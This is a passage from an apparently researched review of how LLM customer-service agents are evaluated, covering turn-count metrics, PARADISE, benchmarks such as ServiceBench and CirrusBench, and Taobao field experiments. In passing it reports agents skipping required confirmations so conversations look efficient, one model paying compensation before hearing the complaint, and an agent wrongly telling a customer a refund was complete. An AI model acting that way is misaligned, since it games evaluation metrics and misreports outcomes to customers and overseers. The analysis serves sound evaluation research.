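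Readers' ratings of a conversation can differ widely from the user's own. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) compares the ratings people gave after chatting with a social chatbot with those of an expert who read the same 100 conversations. Kappa was 0.13 on the five-point scale, and 0.22 when the researchers reduced it to "low" and "high". The expert was harsher, giving 56% low ratings against the users' 40%. The study used only one expert and covered casual chat, where success is mostly a matter of taste, so customer service may be easier to judge from outside. Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues (2015), who work on spoken dialogue systems, argue instead that expert ratings can replace user satisfaction. The coaching results fall in between. Experts recover a good part of what participants felt about usability, but with a correlation of 0.52, readers could still miss many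 unhappy customers.

### The limits of playing a part

Participants have no stake in the outcome. A person playing Ines loses no money if the refund goes to the wrong card, and may be more forgiving than a customer who is $65 short. Participants may also be less patient than real customers because they want to finish and get paid, or more patient because they are paid to be there. Their ratings could therefore be higher or lower than those of real customers.

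Three conversations per scenario are too few to tell whether a particular scenario is hard for people, because the success rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The design suits conclusions about all 165 scenarios together. People in each study also talked to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulated part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the five simulated users kept roughly the same order. But no person talked to that second agent, so neither study can show whether people and simulated users would rank two agents differently, which a company choosing between them needs to know.

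Researchers had similar doubts about recruited callers long before LLM agents existed. In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) compared calls to a bus information line from hired callers with calls from passengers who wanted a bus. Telephone systems that do well with hired callers sometimes disappoint the public, partly because people with a real need behave differently.

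## Turn counts as a measure of efficiency

A program can compute a turn count from a log, and the count doesn't depend on how patient a recruited customer is. It also seems to measure something every customer wants, a short conversation. But a conversation can be short because the agent solved the problem quickly, because it skipped a safeguard or because the customer gave up, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

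### Turns, exchanges, messages and tool calls

Suppose a customer with a faulty router opens a chat with three messages: a greeting, the problem, and the day it began. The agent tests the line with a tool call and replies. The customer sends two more messages. The agent makes two more tool calls, then sends an explanation in one message and a link in another.

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Messages | 8 |
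| Turns | 4 |
| Exchanges | 2 |
| Tool calls | 3 |

In most simulated tests the customer and the agent strictly alternate, so every message is also a turn. Real customers often split one turn across several messages. If a conversation in a company's log has eight messages that make up four turns, a company that compared those eight messages with a benchmark's four turns would wrongly conclude that its agent needs twice as many turns.

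Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built *CirrusBench* from a cloud-computing service's real support tickets. They merged consecutive customer messages into one turn and cut repeated greetings and closing formalities. The edited tickets are easier to replay but shorter than the original conversations.

A conversation with six requests also ought to take longer than a conversation with one. Zhang and colleagues therefore count the turns from when a customer raises a goal to when it succeeds or fails, and average over goals. In their synthetic data, complex conversations average 33.5 turns and medium ones 17.4. But the complex ones contain 8.5 goals instead of 3.7, so they use fewer turns per goal (about 3.9 against 4.7). A single goal still takes longer from start to finish in the complex conversations, because customers set goals aside and return to them. The average leaves out goals that customers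 abandon or that never end, so an agent that leaves hard requests unresolved can look quick.

### PARADISE: success minus cost

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed a formula that weighs a conversation's success against what it calls costs, such as length. The paper started from a comparison of two Italian telephone agents that gave out train times. One repeated what it had heard and asked the caller to say yes or no (explicit confirmation). The other included what it had heard in its next question, and the caller objected only if it was wrong (implicit confirmation). The explicit agent succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers who ran the comparison had no way to tell which difference mattered more.

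Walker and colleagues measure success by the facts the two sides exchange. In a timetable call, these are the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the departure time. Each scenario has a key with the correct values. To compare the conversations with the key, they calculate kappa, treating the conversations as one rater and the key as the other.

The observed agreement is the share of facts that match the key. The agreement expected by chance is estimated by squaring each value's share of the key and adding the squares. In the example, each agent has 100 conversations, which give 400 facts spread over 14 possible values, and chance agreement is 0.079. The explicit agent gets 79.5% of the facts right, for a kappa of 0.777, and the implicit agent gets 59% right, for a kappa of 0.555. Unlike an end-state check, kappa gives credit for a call in which three of the four facts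 are right.

Costs can be anything a designer wants to reduce, such as seconds, turns or apologies. Walker and colleagues use utterances, which are smaller than turns. An agent that says hello, tells the caller to wait for the tone and asks what they need has produced three utterances in one turn. Their sample call with the explicit agent has 23 utterances in 17 turns, and the one with the implicit agent has 10 in 7. They also count repair utterances, which correct a misunderstanding. The explicit call has ten, and the implicit call has half of one because the caller corrected the city and gave the time of day in the same utterance.

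The formula puts everything on a common scale and subtracts:

performance = α × N(κ) − sum over costs of *w* × N(cost)

N(*x*) = (*x* − average of *x*) / standard deviation of *x*

A regression sets the weights α and *w* by finding which combination of success and costs best predicts callers' reported satisfaction. As far as Walker and colleagues knew, nobody had used satisfaction to set such weights before. They illustrate the method with 16 invented callers, eight for each agent.

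| Average | Explicit agent | Implicit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repair utterances | 27 | 10.1 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 6) | 2 | 3.5 |

The regression weights are 0.40 for kappa and 0.78 for repairs. The explicit agent's kappa is 0.24 standard deviations above the average for all 16 callers, and its repairs are 0.69 above. Its performance is therefore 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69, or −0.44, and the implicit agent's is +0.44. With so few callers, the difference could be due to chance (p < 0.07).

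The total number of utterances drops out of the formula because it is closely correlated with the number of repairs (0.91) and adds nothing once the repairs are known. If real callers behaved like the invented ones, a designer should worry less about the length of a conversation than about how often people have to correct the agent.

Once the weights are known, a company can score new conversations without a survey. Walker and colleagues warn against using the weights for other agents or tasks without estimating them again. Scores also depend on which agents are compared. If a much worse third agent is added, the averages move and the first two agents' scores rise, although neither has changed. The success measure treats every correct answer as equally good, so a slow local train counts as much as an express.

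The weights also leave out whatever customers fail to notice. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues gave nearly the same ratings to conversations that passed the end-state check and those that failed it. A regression on those ratings would give success almost no weight, so the formula would favor the agent with the shortest and smoothest conversations, whether or not it completed the task.

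### Optimal turns

Recent measures mostly dispense with the survey. Purwar and Choudhary (2026), in *MM-tau-p²*, run τ²-bench's shop and phone scenarios in both text and speech, and they define two measures of length:

turn efficiency = optimal turns / actual turns

turn overhead = (turns by voice − turns by text) / turns by text

An agent that needs ten turns where eight would do has a turn efficiency of 0.8. If it takes eight turns in text and ten by voice, its turn overhead is 0.25. Purwar and Choudhary consider an overhead under 0.2 minimal and one over 0.5 excessive.

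Their paper gives no rule for finding the optimal number of turns, and the scores depend heavily on which number the tester chooses. Agent A took eight turns to send Ines's refund to the wrong card, and agent B took ten to send it to the right one. If the tester takes the shortest conversation as the optimum, agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.8. If the tester takes the shortest correct conversation, agent B scores 1 and agent A scores 1.25, which is above the scale's maximum of 1. A score above the maximum would at least be a useful sign that the agent had left something out.

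Turn efficiency was between 0.96 and 0.99 in every condition that Purwar and Choudhary tested, but the agents got only 38% to 49% of the critical details right, such as order numbers and dates, and recovered from between 4% and 36% of errors. The measure therefore did not separate good conversations from bad ones. The voice conversations about phones were sometimes slightly shorter than the typed ones, with an overhead of −0.06. Purwar and Choudhary suspect that similar negative values in the shop conversations arose because the agent had oversimplified the task.

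They also combine their measures into one total, in which efficiency has a weight of 20%. Because the agents score so well on efficiency and so badly on nearly everything else, efficiency contributes far more than 20% of the total. In the phone setting, when the agent had no information about the customer and GPT-4.1 was the judge, the total was 0.437. About 0.18 of that, or two-fifths, came from efficiency, as calculated from the published averages.

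The user effort score is the most informative measure in that efficiency group. It counts how often the customer had to repeat, correct or restate something, similar to PARADISE's measure of repair utterances. It averaged between 0.41 and 0.51.

### Skipped steps in real support tickets

Yu and colleagues measure an agent's efficiency by comparing its replies with a human worker's. They use 1,925 tickets that all ended with a solution. In each ticket, an LLM marked the checkpoints, the points where the worker's reply moved the case forward. The agent receives the customer's real message and writes its own reply, and an LLM judge checks whether it contains the essentials of the worker's reply at that checkpoint. If it does, the judge also compares it with the worker's later replies, so an agent that explains the whole solution at once gets credit for several checkpoints.

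When the match fails, another LLM decides whether the customer's next real message would still make sense after what the agent wrote. If it would, the test continues from there; otherwise, the test ends.

The logical jump is the number of checkpoints solved minus the number of successful replies it took. The normalized efficiency index divides it by the largest jump possible:

index = logical jump / (*k* − 1)

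Here *k* is the number of checkpoints solved. The formula would divide by zero when *k* is 1, so Yu and colleagues set the index to 1 in that case. They set it to 0 if the agent solved nothing.

| What the agent does | Checkpoints solved | Successful replies | Logical jump | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains everything in one reply | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Covers two checkpoints in each of two replies | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
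| Goes step by step, as the worker did | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Solves the first step, then gets stuck | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If fewer turns count as more efficient, the top score goes to an agent that gets stuck after one step and the bottom score to one that solves the whole case in as many turns as the worker.

This flaw probably affects the published results. On tickets that required tools, GPT-5 solved the most cases completely (16.7%) and had the largest average logical jump of the nine models (0.261), yet it had the lowest efficiency index, at 10.7%. GPT-4o solved only 6.8% but had an index of 10.9%. On tickets without tools, GPT-5 led on all three measures. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates are probably out of date, but the flaw in the index still applies.

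GPT-5's success fell steeply as tickets got longer. It completely solved 45.8% of tickets with one checkpoint, 17.4% of those with three and 5.3% of those with five or more. The index was nearly the same for tickets with two checkpoints (0.33) and those with five or more (0.35). On tickets with one checkpoint there is nothing to skip, so the index reflects only success, and its value of 0.58 equals the share of those tickets that GPT-5 solved in at least one of two attempts.

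Yu and colleagues also compared kinds of reply. About 63% of the checkpoints call for a solution and about 15% for a question to the customer. The agents did best on solutions and worst on questions. Where the worker had asked for a missing detail, the agents tended to propose a fix immediately and treat the case as closed. This is efficient by turn count, since every question adds an exchange.

The prompt may be partly responsible. It instructs agents to clear up ambiguities, but also to "minimize unnecessary clarification cycles" and to use tools and documents before asking the customer anything. The method also puts agents at a disadvantage when they ask a good question the worker never asked. The customer's messages are fixed, so the question goes unanswered, and the judge compares the reply only with the worker's. The judge agreed with human experts on 129 of 141 replies.

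The same data show that turns are not equal units of time. GPT-5 generated about nine times as many tokens (pieces of words) per reply as GPT-4o, so a GPT-5 conversation with half as many turns could still keep the customer waiting longer.

### When the quicker agent is worse

Suppose agents E and F handle the same 100 cases. Agent E resolves 60 cases in six turns each and fails on the other 40 after seven turns each. Agent F resolves 90 cases in eight turns each and fails on the other 10 after nine turns each.

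| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved | 60 | 90 |
| Total turns | 640 | 810 |
| Turns per case | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| Turns per resolved case | 10.7 | 9.0 |

Agent E wins on average length and loses once the failed conversations count as part of the cost of the successful ones.

Leaving out the failures doesn't fix the problem. Agent E's resolved conversations average six turns and agent F's average eight, but agent E may look faster because it resolved only the easy cases. Suppose agent F resolved the same 60 cases in an average of 5.5 turns. It also resolved 30 cases that agent E didn't, and those took an average of 13 turns. Agent F's overall average would still be eight, even though it was faster on the cases both agents resolved. A fair comparison of speed should use only those cases.

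Turns per resolved case has a natural meaning. It is the number of turns a customer would need, on average, if they kept starting again with the same agent until it worked and every attempt had the same chance. That is optimistic, because GPT-4o in τ-bench was nearly certain to fail some scenarios however often it tried. A company can put a price on failure instead. If a failed case costs the customer *c* more turns, perhaps with a human worker, the expected totals are

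agent E: 6.4 + 0.4 × *c*

agent F: 8.1 + 0.1 × *c*

The two are equal when *c* is about 5.7. Agent E is the better choice only if fixing a failure takes fewer than six turns, and customers who have to explain everything again to a human agent will often need more. Measuring failures in turns also leaves out financial losses, such as a refund sent to a thief's card.

All of these figures depend on what counts as resolved. Suppose 20 of agent E's 40 failures were correct transfers to a worker. If the tester counts them as resolved, agent E needs 640 / 80 = 8.0 turns per resolved case and is ahead again. Purwar and Choudhary found that LLM judges can't judge this reliably. In several of their conversations, the agent found that the customer's SIM card was locked and correctly transferred the customer. The same judge, with the same instructions, counted some of these transfers as successes and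 others as failures. A more explicit instruction fixed only some of the contradictions.

### Complaints, compensation and customers who leave

Test data based on customer complaints show the same problem. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ServiceBench, a benchmark built from public complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery companies on the social network X. GPT-5 plays a customer who knows the whole story but reveals it gradually, depending on how the agent responds. The conversation ends when the customer accepts an offer or walks away. An LLM judge scores how the agent treated the customer, how it ran the process and how fair the remedy was, each from 1 to 5. The quality column below gives the mean of these scores over the five industries.

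| Agent | Turns | Words per turn | Quality | Customer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.7 | 64 | 3.65 | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 10.3 | 62 | 3.58 | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.8 | 54 | 3.10 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 68 | 2.96 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.0 | 51 | 2.75 | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1 | 42 | 2.54 | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.8 | 57 | 2.43 | 57% |

The two best agents had the shortest and the longest conversations. Llama 3.3 70B took nearly as many turns as GPT-5 but did far worse. It also wrote about as many words per conversation as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, roughly 430, but over ten turns instead of seven. Ng and colleagues conclude that neither longer replies nor more turns necessarily mean progress on the complaint. GPT-5 served as an agent, the customer and the main judge, but three other LLM judges ranked the agents in broadly the same order.

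Qwen3-32B is nearly as brief as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its customers accept an offer about as often. But it offered compensation in its first turn in 92% of conversations, when the customer had disclosed about 19% of the relevant facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 31% of conversations. Qwen3-32B also gave away about 40% more money on average. A company that looked only at turns and acceptances would judge the two agents equally good and miss that Qwen3-32B keeps conversations short by paying customers before they have fully explained the problem.

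Conversations also get shorter when customers leave early. Depending on the industry, 33% to 48% of GPT-4o mini's customers left without a resolution, compared with 1% to 5% of GPT-5's, so GPT-4o mini's conversations were short partly because customers left.

A turn cap has the same effect in tests where the simulated customer never loses patience. If an agent settles 80 of 100 cases in six turns and loops for 40 turns on the other 20, its true average is 12.8 turns. A cap of 30 turns lowers the average to 10.8, and a cap of ten lowers it to 6.8. The reduction is largest for agents that loop longest. A tester should report the share of conversations that hit the cap next to the average, or use the median, which here is six turns with or without a cap.

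### Long messages in few turns

An agent can halve its turn count by asking for the email address, order number, reason, condition of the item and preferred refund in one message. The customer still types just as much, and a caller would have to remember all five questions.

Counting words would catch long-winded replies that turn counts miss. Ng and colleagues tested whether their judge rewarded long-winded agents and found the opposite. After they allowed for differences between agents and scenarios, each doubling of the words an agent wrote in a conversation went with a quality score about 0.2 points lower and a score for how the agent treated the customer about 0.4 points lower. This doesn't prove that brevity helps, because a complaint that is going badly also takes more words.

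*MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) separates the amount of talk from the number of turns. Two copies of a model play a cooperative game in which each holds information the other lacks. In one game, a player describes a photograph and the other picks it out of six. Each player may use 128 tokens in total, spread over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Any plan that works in two turns also works in 16, since the players can split the same messages into pieces. More turns should therefore never hurt, and should help players who use them to ask questions.

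In most of the games, accuracy stayed flat or fell when the models had more turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning answered questions about a pair of images correctly 61.5% of the time with two turns and 58.8% with 16. The decline was clearest in the picture-choosing games, where the models stopped too soon. With 16 turns available, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average in the photograph game, although the prompt urged players not to finish until they were sure. Accuracy rose clearly in only one game, where players had to find the one person on both of their lists. The models mostly guessed names in that game, and with 16 turns available, a program that guessed at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

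People who had played a similar photograph game in an earlier study chose correctly 86% to 91% of the time, more often than the models. They averaged 5.5 turns and about 60 words in total for both players, and half their turns were five words or shorter. Nearly nine in ten of their conversations contained an "okay", an "um" or something similar. The comparison is rough because the people were speaking, had no word limit, chose among 12 other pictures instead of six, and were trying to finish as many rounds as possible in five minutes. Still, they used fewer words and got better results with short, frequent turns, so a test that deducts a fixed amount for each turn would penalize a habit that seems to serve people well.

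### When one more question pays

An agent should ask another question when the answer is likely to improve the outcome by more than enough to make up for the inconvenience to the customer. Suppose a customer with two open orders asks to cancel "my order", and an agent that guesses is right half the time. Suppose also that a correct cancellation is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each question subtracts 0.1. Asking which order the customer means raises the chance of success from 50% to perhaps 95%, a gain of 0.45, so the question is worth asking. Asking "are you sure?" afterwards might raise it from 95% to 97%, a gain of only 0.02, so the second question isn't. But if a wrong cancellation loses the customer a seat on a full flight, and the difference between right and wrong is worth 10 instead of 1, the second question gains 0.2 and is worth asking.

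*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to about 6,700 ambiguous requests, mostly factual questions, with a few hundred product searches. The assistant may ask a simulated user up to five questions before answering. It earns a reward of 1 for identifying what the user meant, with deductions for every token it generates, for useless questions, and for having to be forced into an answer at the end. Regret is the gap between this reward and that of a reference program that knows the possible meanings and plans its questions.

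The table shows five of the models on the factual questions. The average number of turns that Ta and colleagues report is effectively the number of questions asked.

| Assistant | Questions asked | Meaning identified | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.38 | 83.9% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 79.3% | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.14 | 79.5% | 0.44 |
| K2-V2 | 0.00 | 39.1% | 0.27 |
| K2-Think V2 | 4.08 | 74.5% | −4.24 |

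GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout understood users equally often, but Llama 4 Scout asked almost twice as many questions and received a third less reward. K2-V2 almost never asked anything, so it would rank best by turn count alone, but it was wrong most of the time. K2-Think V2 lost nearly all of its reward to the penalty for generated text, which averaged 4.58, rather than to penalties for its questions. Much of that text was probably reasoning that no user would have read. A different penalty per token would change its score greatly, and the right penalty depends on who pays for the tokens.

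On the product searches, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked fewer questions than Llama 4 Maverick (2.08 against 2.39) and had a slightly lower token cost, but earned a lower reward (0.43 against 0.47). Ta and colleagues conclude that brevity alone is not enough.

### How much the customer talks

A turn count depends on both the agent and the customer, and testers control the customer. Simulated customers tend to volunteer their details early, so GPT-4o, playing the customer, finished one of Zhou and colleagues' return tasks in three turns, while a person needed eight. A test with such customers doesn't penalize an agent that never asks questions.

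Ta and colleagues measured how the simulated user's character affects question counts and success rates. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 1.07 questions on average when the user was cooperative, 1.98 when the user was vague and 2.33 when the user contradicted themselves, while its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Llama 4 Maverick went from 1.63 to 2.47 questions, and its success rate stayed at about 77%. Llama 4 Maverick's extra questions make it somewhat more resilient to difficult users, although Qwen 3.5 Flash looks more efficient when the user is cooperative.

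Turn counts change even when one cooperative customer simulator replaces another. When Ng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the customer, conversations with all seven agents got 8% to 20% shorter. The order of the agents by length stayed almost the same, so comparisons within one test may be more reliable than comparisons between tests.

Ng and colleagues also gave some agents the customer's complete story at the start. All three quality scores rose, and the agents engaged more with the complaint. When agents had to draw the story out themselves, the conversation often stayed polite, but they learned little and made little progress. A benchmark whose customers disclose everything in the first message can't detect this weakness, and its turn counts will be lowest for the agents that need the most help.

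### Turns that the policy requires

In τ-bench, the shop's policy requires the agent to list the details of a change and wait for approval. Each confirmation adds about two turns, but the end-state check doesn't measure whether it took place. An agent that skips every confirmation will therefore have shorter conversations and, as long as it guesses right, the same success rate.

Skipped confirmations may partly explain the near-perfect turn efficiency of the agents in MM-tau-p². Purwar and Choudhary measured how often agents asked for confirmation when the situation called for it, for instance because the speech recognition was uncertain. Agents did so in 36% to 49% of cases in the shop setting and in only 16% to 27% in the phone company setting. Purwar and Choudhary want agents to get explicit confirmation before every irreversible action, such as a cancellation or a charge, and treat a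 single exception as a critical failure. Ta and colleagues likewise accept that an extra confirmation may be better than the shortest conversation when the stakes are high.

The old argument about the train timetable agents was also about confirmation, and whether an agent should confirm depends on how serious a mistake would be. A caller who hears about a train from the wrong city can correct the agent in the next sentence, but a customer whose ticket is gone can't. A tester can allow for this by counting only the turns beyond the minimum that the policy requires for each scenario. Agent A's eight turns are then no better than agent B's ten, because B used the two extra turns for a refusal that the shop's rules required.

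## Field experiments with real customers

Customers on a live service have money at stake, so companies care whether they complain, come back or give up. But a live service has no answer key to check chats against, so companies rely on logs and surveys, which mainly record chat duration, customer ratings and repeat contact.

A company that compares this month's figures with last month's can't separate the effect of a new AI system from that of a sale, a holiday or a change in the returns policy. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by giving the system to workers chosen at random and comparing their results with those of workers without it. Alibaba ran two such experiments in 2024 on Taobao, its online marketplace, where a simpler chatbot answers customers first and passes on those it can't help. In one, an LLM wrote suggestions for the human workers who took over, and in the other,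 an LLM agent talked to the customers itself.

### Suggestions that only the worker sees

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that drafts a short diagnosis of the customer's problem and a short proposed solution during a chat. For example, it might identify a question about the status of an exchange and offer to speed the exchange up. The worker could send a draft with one click, edit it or ignore it.

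Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen workers for four weeks, from January 23 to February 19, 2024. Another 3,045 worked without it. All 5,940 had been in the job for less than a year. The data also cover the four weeks before the experiment, which brings the total to 2.56 million chats.

The researchers estimated the assistant's effect by subtracting the change in results for workers without access from the change for workers with access. Ratings of workers with access rose by 0.11 points between the two periods, but the estimated effect is 0.042, so more than half of the rise probably had other causes.

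| Measure | Typical value | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Chat duration | 7.8 minutes | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 3.46 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 38% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

The two effect columns differ because workers used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. To estimate the effect of use, the researchers essentially divided the effect of access by the increase in use that access caused. For ratings, that increase was 0.228 on an average worker's day, so the estimated effect of use is 0.042 / 0.228, or about 0.184. The division is valid only if access has no effect on workers who ignore the suggestions. Ni and colleagues found no effect on workers who never used one.

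A rise of 0.042 is about what would happen if one rater in a hundred gave a 5 instead of a 1. Access had no detectable effect on repeat contact, and the estimate is precise enough that a change of more than about 0.4 percentage points in either direction is unlikely.

Ni and colleagues attribute this to Taobao's rules on which remedies a worker may offer, which the assistant didn't change. A quicker diagnosis and a better-written message make the chat more pleasant, but they don't get a customer a refund that the rules forbid.

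The assistant also changed how workers and customers talked. Workers who used it replied faster, even near the end of the chat, when the assistant no longer offered suggestions, and they sent more messages per customer message. Customers wrote shorter messages, uploaded fewer pictures and more often answered with a brief yes.

#### Which workers gained

The researchers also split the workers into fifths by their average rating before the experiment. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest.

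Both figures are probably exaggerated. A worker had only about 37 ratings in the four weeks before the experiment, and an average of 37 such ratings is typically off by about 0.3 points. The lowest fifth therefore includes many workers who had been unlucky and whose ratings would have recovered without the assistant. The published regression appears to assume the same trend over time for every fifth, so it would count that recovery as an effect of the assistant. The estimate for full use also seems too high, because it implies that the lowest fifth's average would rise from 2.18 to 4.33, which is better than the highest fifth had managed without the assistant. The overall effect of 0.042 doesn't have this problem.

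The decline among the best-rated workers also appears in measures other than ratings. Repeat contact rose by 0.9 points in that fifth. Full use of the suggestions made their replies 9% slower and raised the share of customers who came back within ten minutes by 3.5 points. Workers on Taobao handle two or three chats at once, and Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant led the best ones to spend more time in their other chats. The evidence for that shift is weaker.

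### An agent with a human supervisor

In the second experiment, the LLM replied to customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that identifies the customer's problem, asks follow-up questions and applies Taobao's standard procedures. The agent took only chats about standardised problems, which the company labelled AI-eligible and which made up 5.8% of the total.

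Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent on eligible chats while handling all other chats themselves. Another 345 workers handled all their chats without it. The experiment ran from August 15 to 31, 2024, and the data contain 680,676 chats.

A supervisor could take over at any time. Two monitoring programs could also hand a chat over, one when the customer's request went beyond the agent's abilities and the other when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. In one sample transcript, a customer had paid 653 and been refunded 598. The agent apologised, followed its procedure and replied that the refund had gone through without any problem. The customer asked where the money was. A worker took over, found that the refund claim had left out a service fee and refunded the rest, and the customer thanked the worker warmly.

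| Effect of the agent | Eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat duration | −15.5% | −1.8% | −3.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055 (not significant) |
| Repeat contact within seven days | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |

The paper reports the first figure as 16.8%, which is the change in the logarithm of duration treated as a percentage. The table gives the actual percentage change.

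A fall of 0.412 in the average rating of eligible chats is equivalent to about one rater in ten giving a 1 instead of a 5. A company that tracked only its average over all chats would have missed this fall, because few chats were eligible and ratings of the others rose. Supervisors switched away from those other chats less often, which may be why customers in them were happier.

"Not significant" also means something different here than in the first experiment, because the estimate for repeat contact in eligible chats is consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about five points. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the estimate was almost the same, at 2.5 points, but slightly less uncertain, and it became significant. The agent may well have resolved somewhat fewer problems than the workers did.

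#### Handing over

The researchers also sorted the agent's chats by how they ended and matched each one to a similar chat that a worker had handled alone. They matched chats by the kind of problem, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's record.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.86 |
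| A program handed over a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.01 |
| A program handed over an unhappy customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |

The chats that the agent finished alone account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings. They took about half as long, and customers came back no more often, but their ratings fell by 0.86 points. Chats that went to a worker because the agent couldn't handle them took longer and got the same ratings as if a worker had handled them throughout.

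The row for unhappy customers makes the agent look worse than it should, because the researchers could match chats on how they began but not on how they developed. A chat enters that row only if the customer became frustrated, while most of the workers' chats matched with it presumably went smoothly. The same problem makes the agent look better than it should in the first row, since the chats that needed no intervention were probably easier.

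Workers also put less effort into chats with unhappy customers, sending fewer messages after taking over, asking for less information and proposing weaker solutions. Wang and colleagues argue that the program handed these chats over too late, when workers saw little chance of repairing them. The pay scheme may have contributed, because workers' pay depended partly on service quality for ineligible chats but only on the number of chats for eligible ones.

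### Speed, ratings and resolution

The largest field study of this kind outside Taobao concerns technical support, where a chat lasts about 40 minutes. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 workers at a large American seller of business software as the company introduced an assistant based on GPT-3, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Managers decided who got it and when, so the study compares workers who received it at different times. A small pilot that assigned about 50 workers at random gave similar results.

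The main measure was resolutions per hour, the number of problems a worker solves in an hour. It is roughly the product of two other measures:

resolutions per hour = chats per hour × resolution rate

Before they had the assistant, workers handled 2.4 chats an hour and resolved 82% of them, or 1.97 an hour. The assistant raised the number resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15%. Nearly all the gain came from workers handling 0.37 more chats an hour. The resolution rate rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance. Customer satisfaction, the share of customers who would recommend the worker minus the share who wouldn't, did not change. An individual customer was therefore about as likely as before to get the problem solved, but spent 3.7 fewer minutes on it.

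| | Taobao, suggestions to workers | Taobao, supervised agent (eligible chats) | Software support, suggestions to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −1.1% | −15.5% | −8.5% |
| Customers' opinion | Rating +0.042 | Rating −0.412 | No change |
| Resolution | No change in repeat contact | Repeat contact +2.3 points (not significant) | Resolution rate +1.3 points (not significant) |

All three systems made chats faster, but none clearly changed how many problems got solved. Customers' opinions improved with one system, worsened with another and didn't change with the third. A company therefore can't tell from an agent's speed whether customers will like it, or from a good rating whether it solved their problem. The same was true of ratings when people played the customer.

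These models are old, and the τ-bench scores show how much agents have improved since 2024. An agent built today would probably need human help less often, so the figures for handed-over chats are probably out of date. It is harder to say whether its ratings would be better, because most of the fall in ratings came from chats the agent handled without help. But newer models write better, and the wording may have been part of the problem.

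### Who leaves a rating

Customers rated 15% of the chats in the first Taobao experiment and 17% in the second, and those who left ratings are probably not typical. Ratings in the first experiment averaged 3.49 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.80. The standard deviation would be 1.41 if ratings were spread evenly over the five points, and 1.94 if customers gave only 1s and 5s with the same average. So most raters were at one extreme or the other. Either Taobao's customers have unusually strong opinions, or those with moderate opinions tend not to leave a rating.

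In both experiments, customers were equally likely to leave a rating whichever group of workers served them. This makes the comparison between the groups fairer, but the kinds of customers who left ratings could still differ.

A company that only tracks its average rating may see it rise when service gets worse, because the average depends on which customers respond. Suppose 1,000 people contact an agent, and 300 would rate it 5, 500 would rate it 4 and 200 would rate it 1, for a true average of 3.7. If 20% of the first group, 5% of the second and 30% of the third submit a rating, the company receives 60 fives, 25 fours and 60 ones, which average 3.17. Now suppose the agent gets worse at keeping angry customers in the conversation, and half of them leave before the survey appears. The company then receives only 30 ones, and the average rises to 3.74. The share of customers who submit a rating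 falls from 14.5% to 11.5%, so publishing that share with the average would at least give a warning.

### Repeat contact and the customers who give up

Repeat contact can be tracked for every customer, including those who never leave a rating. It measures resolution indirectly, on the assumption that customers with unsolved problems come back.

Some customers with unsolved problems don't return. Suppose one agent leaves 30 of 100 customers with an unsolved problem, and 27 of them return. Another leaves 50 unsolved, but it is so exasperating that only 20 return. The second agent has the lower repeat-contact rate, 20% against 27%, but gives worse service. In the chats that the Taobao agent finished alone, customers may have disliked its style but got what they needed, as Wang and colleagues believe, or some may have decided there was no point in asking again.

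The measure can also err in the other direction, by counting a repeat contact when nothing went wrong. A customer may ask on Tuesday whether Monday's refund has gone through, or may argue with a correct refusal. Ines, the customer with the kettle, might well write again after agent B refused to refund the debit card, but she would have no reason to write again to agent A, so agent A would probably do better on both ratings and repeat contact.

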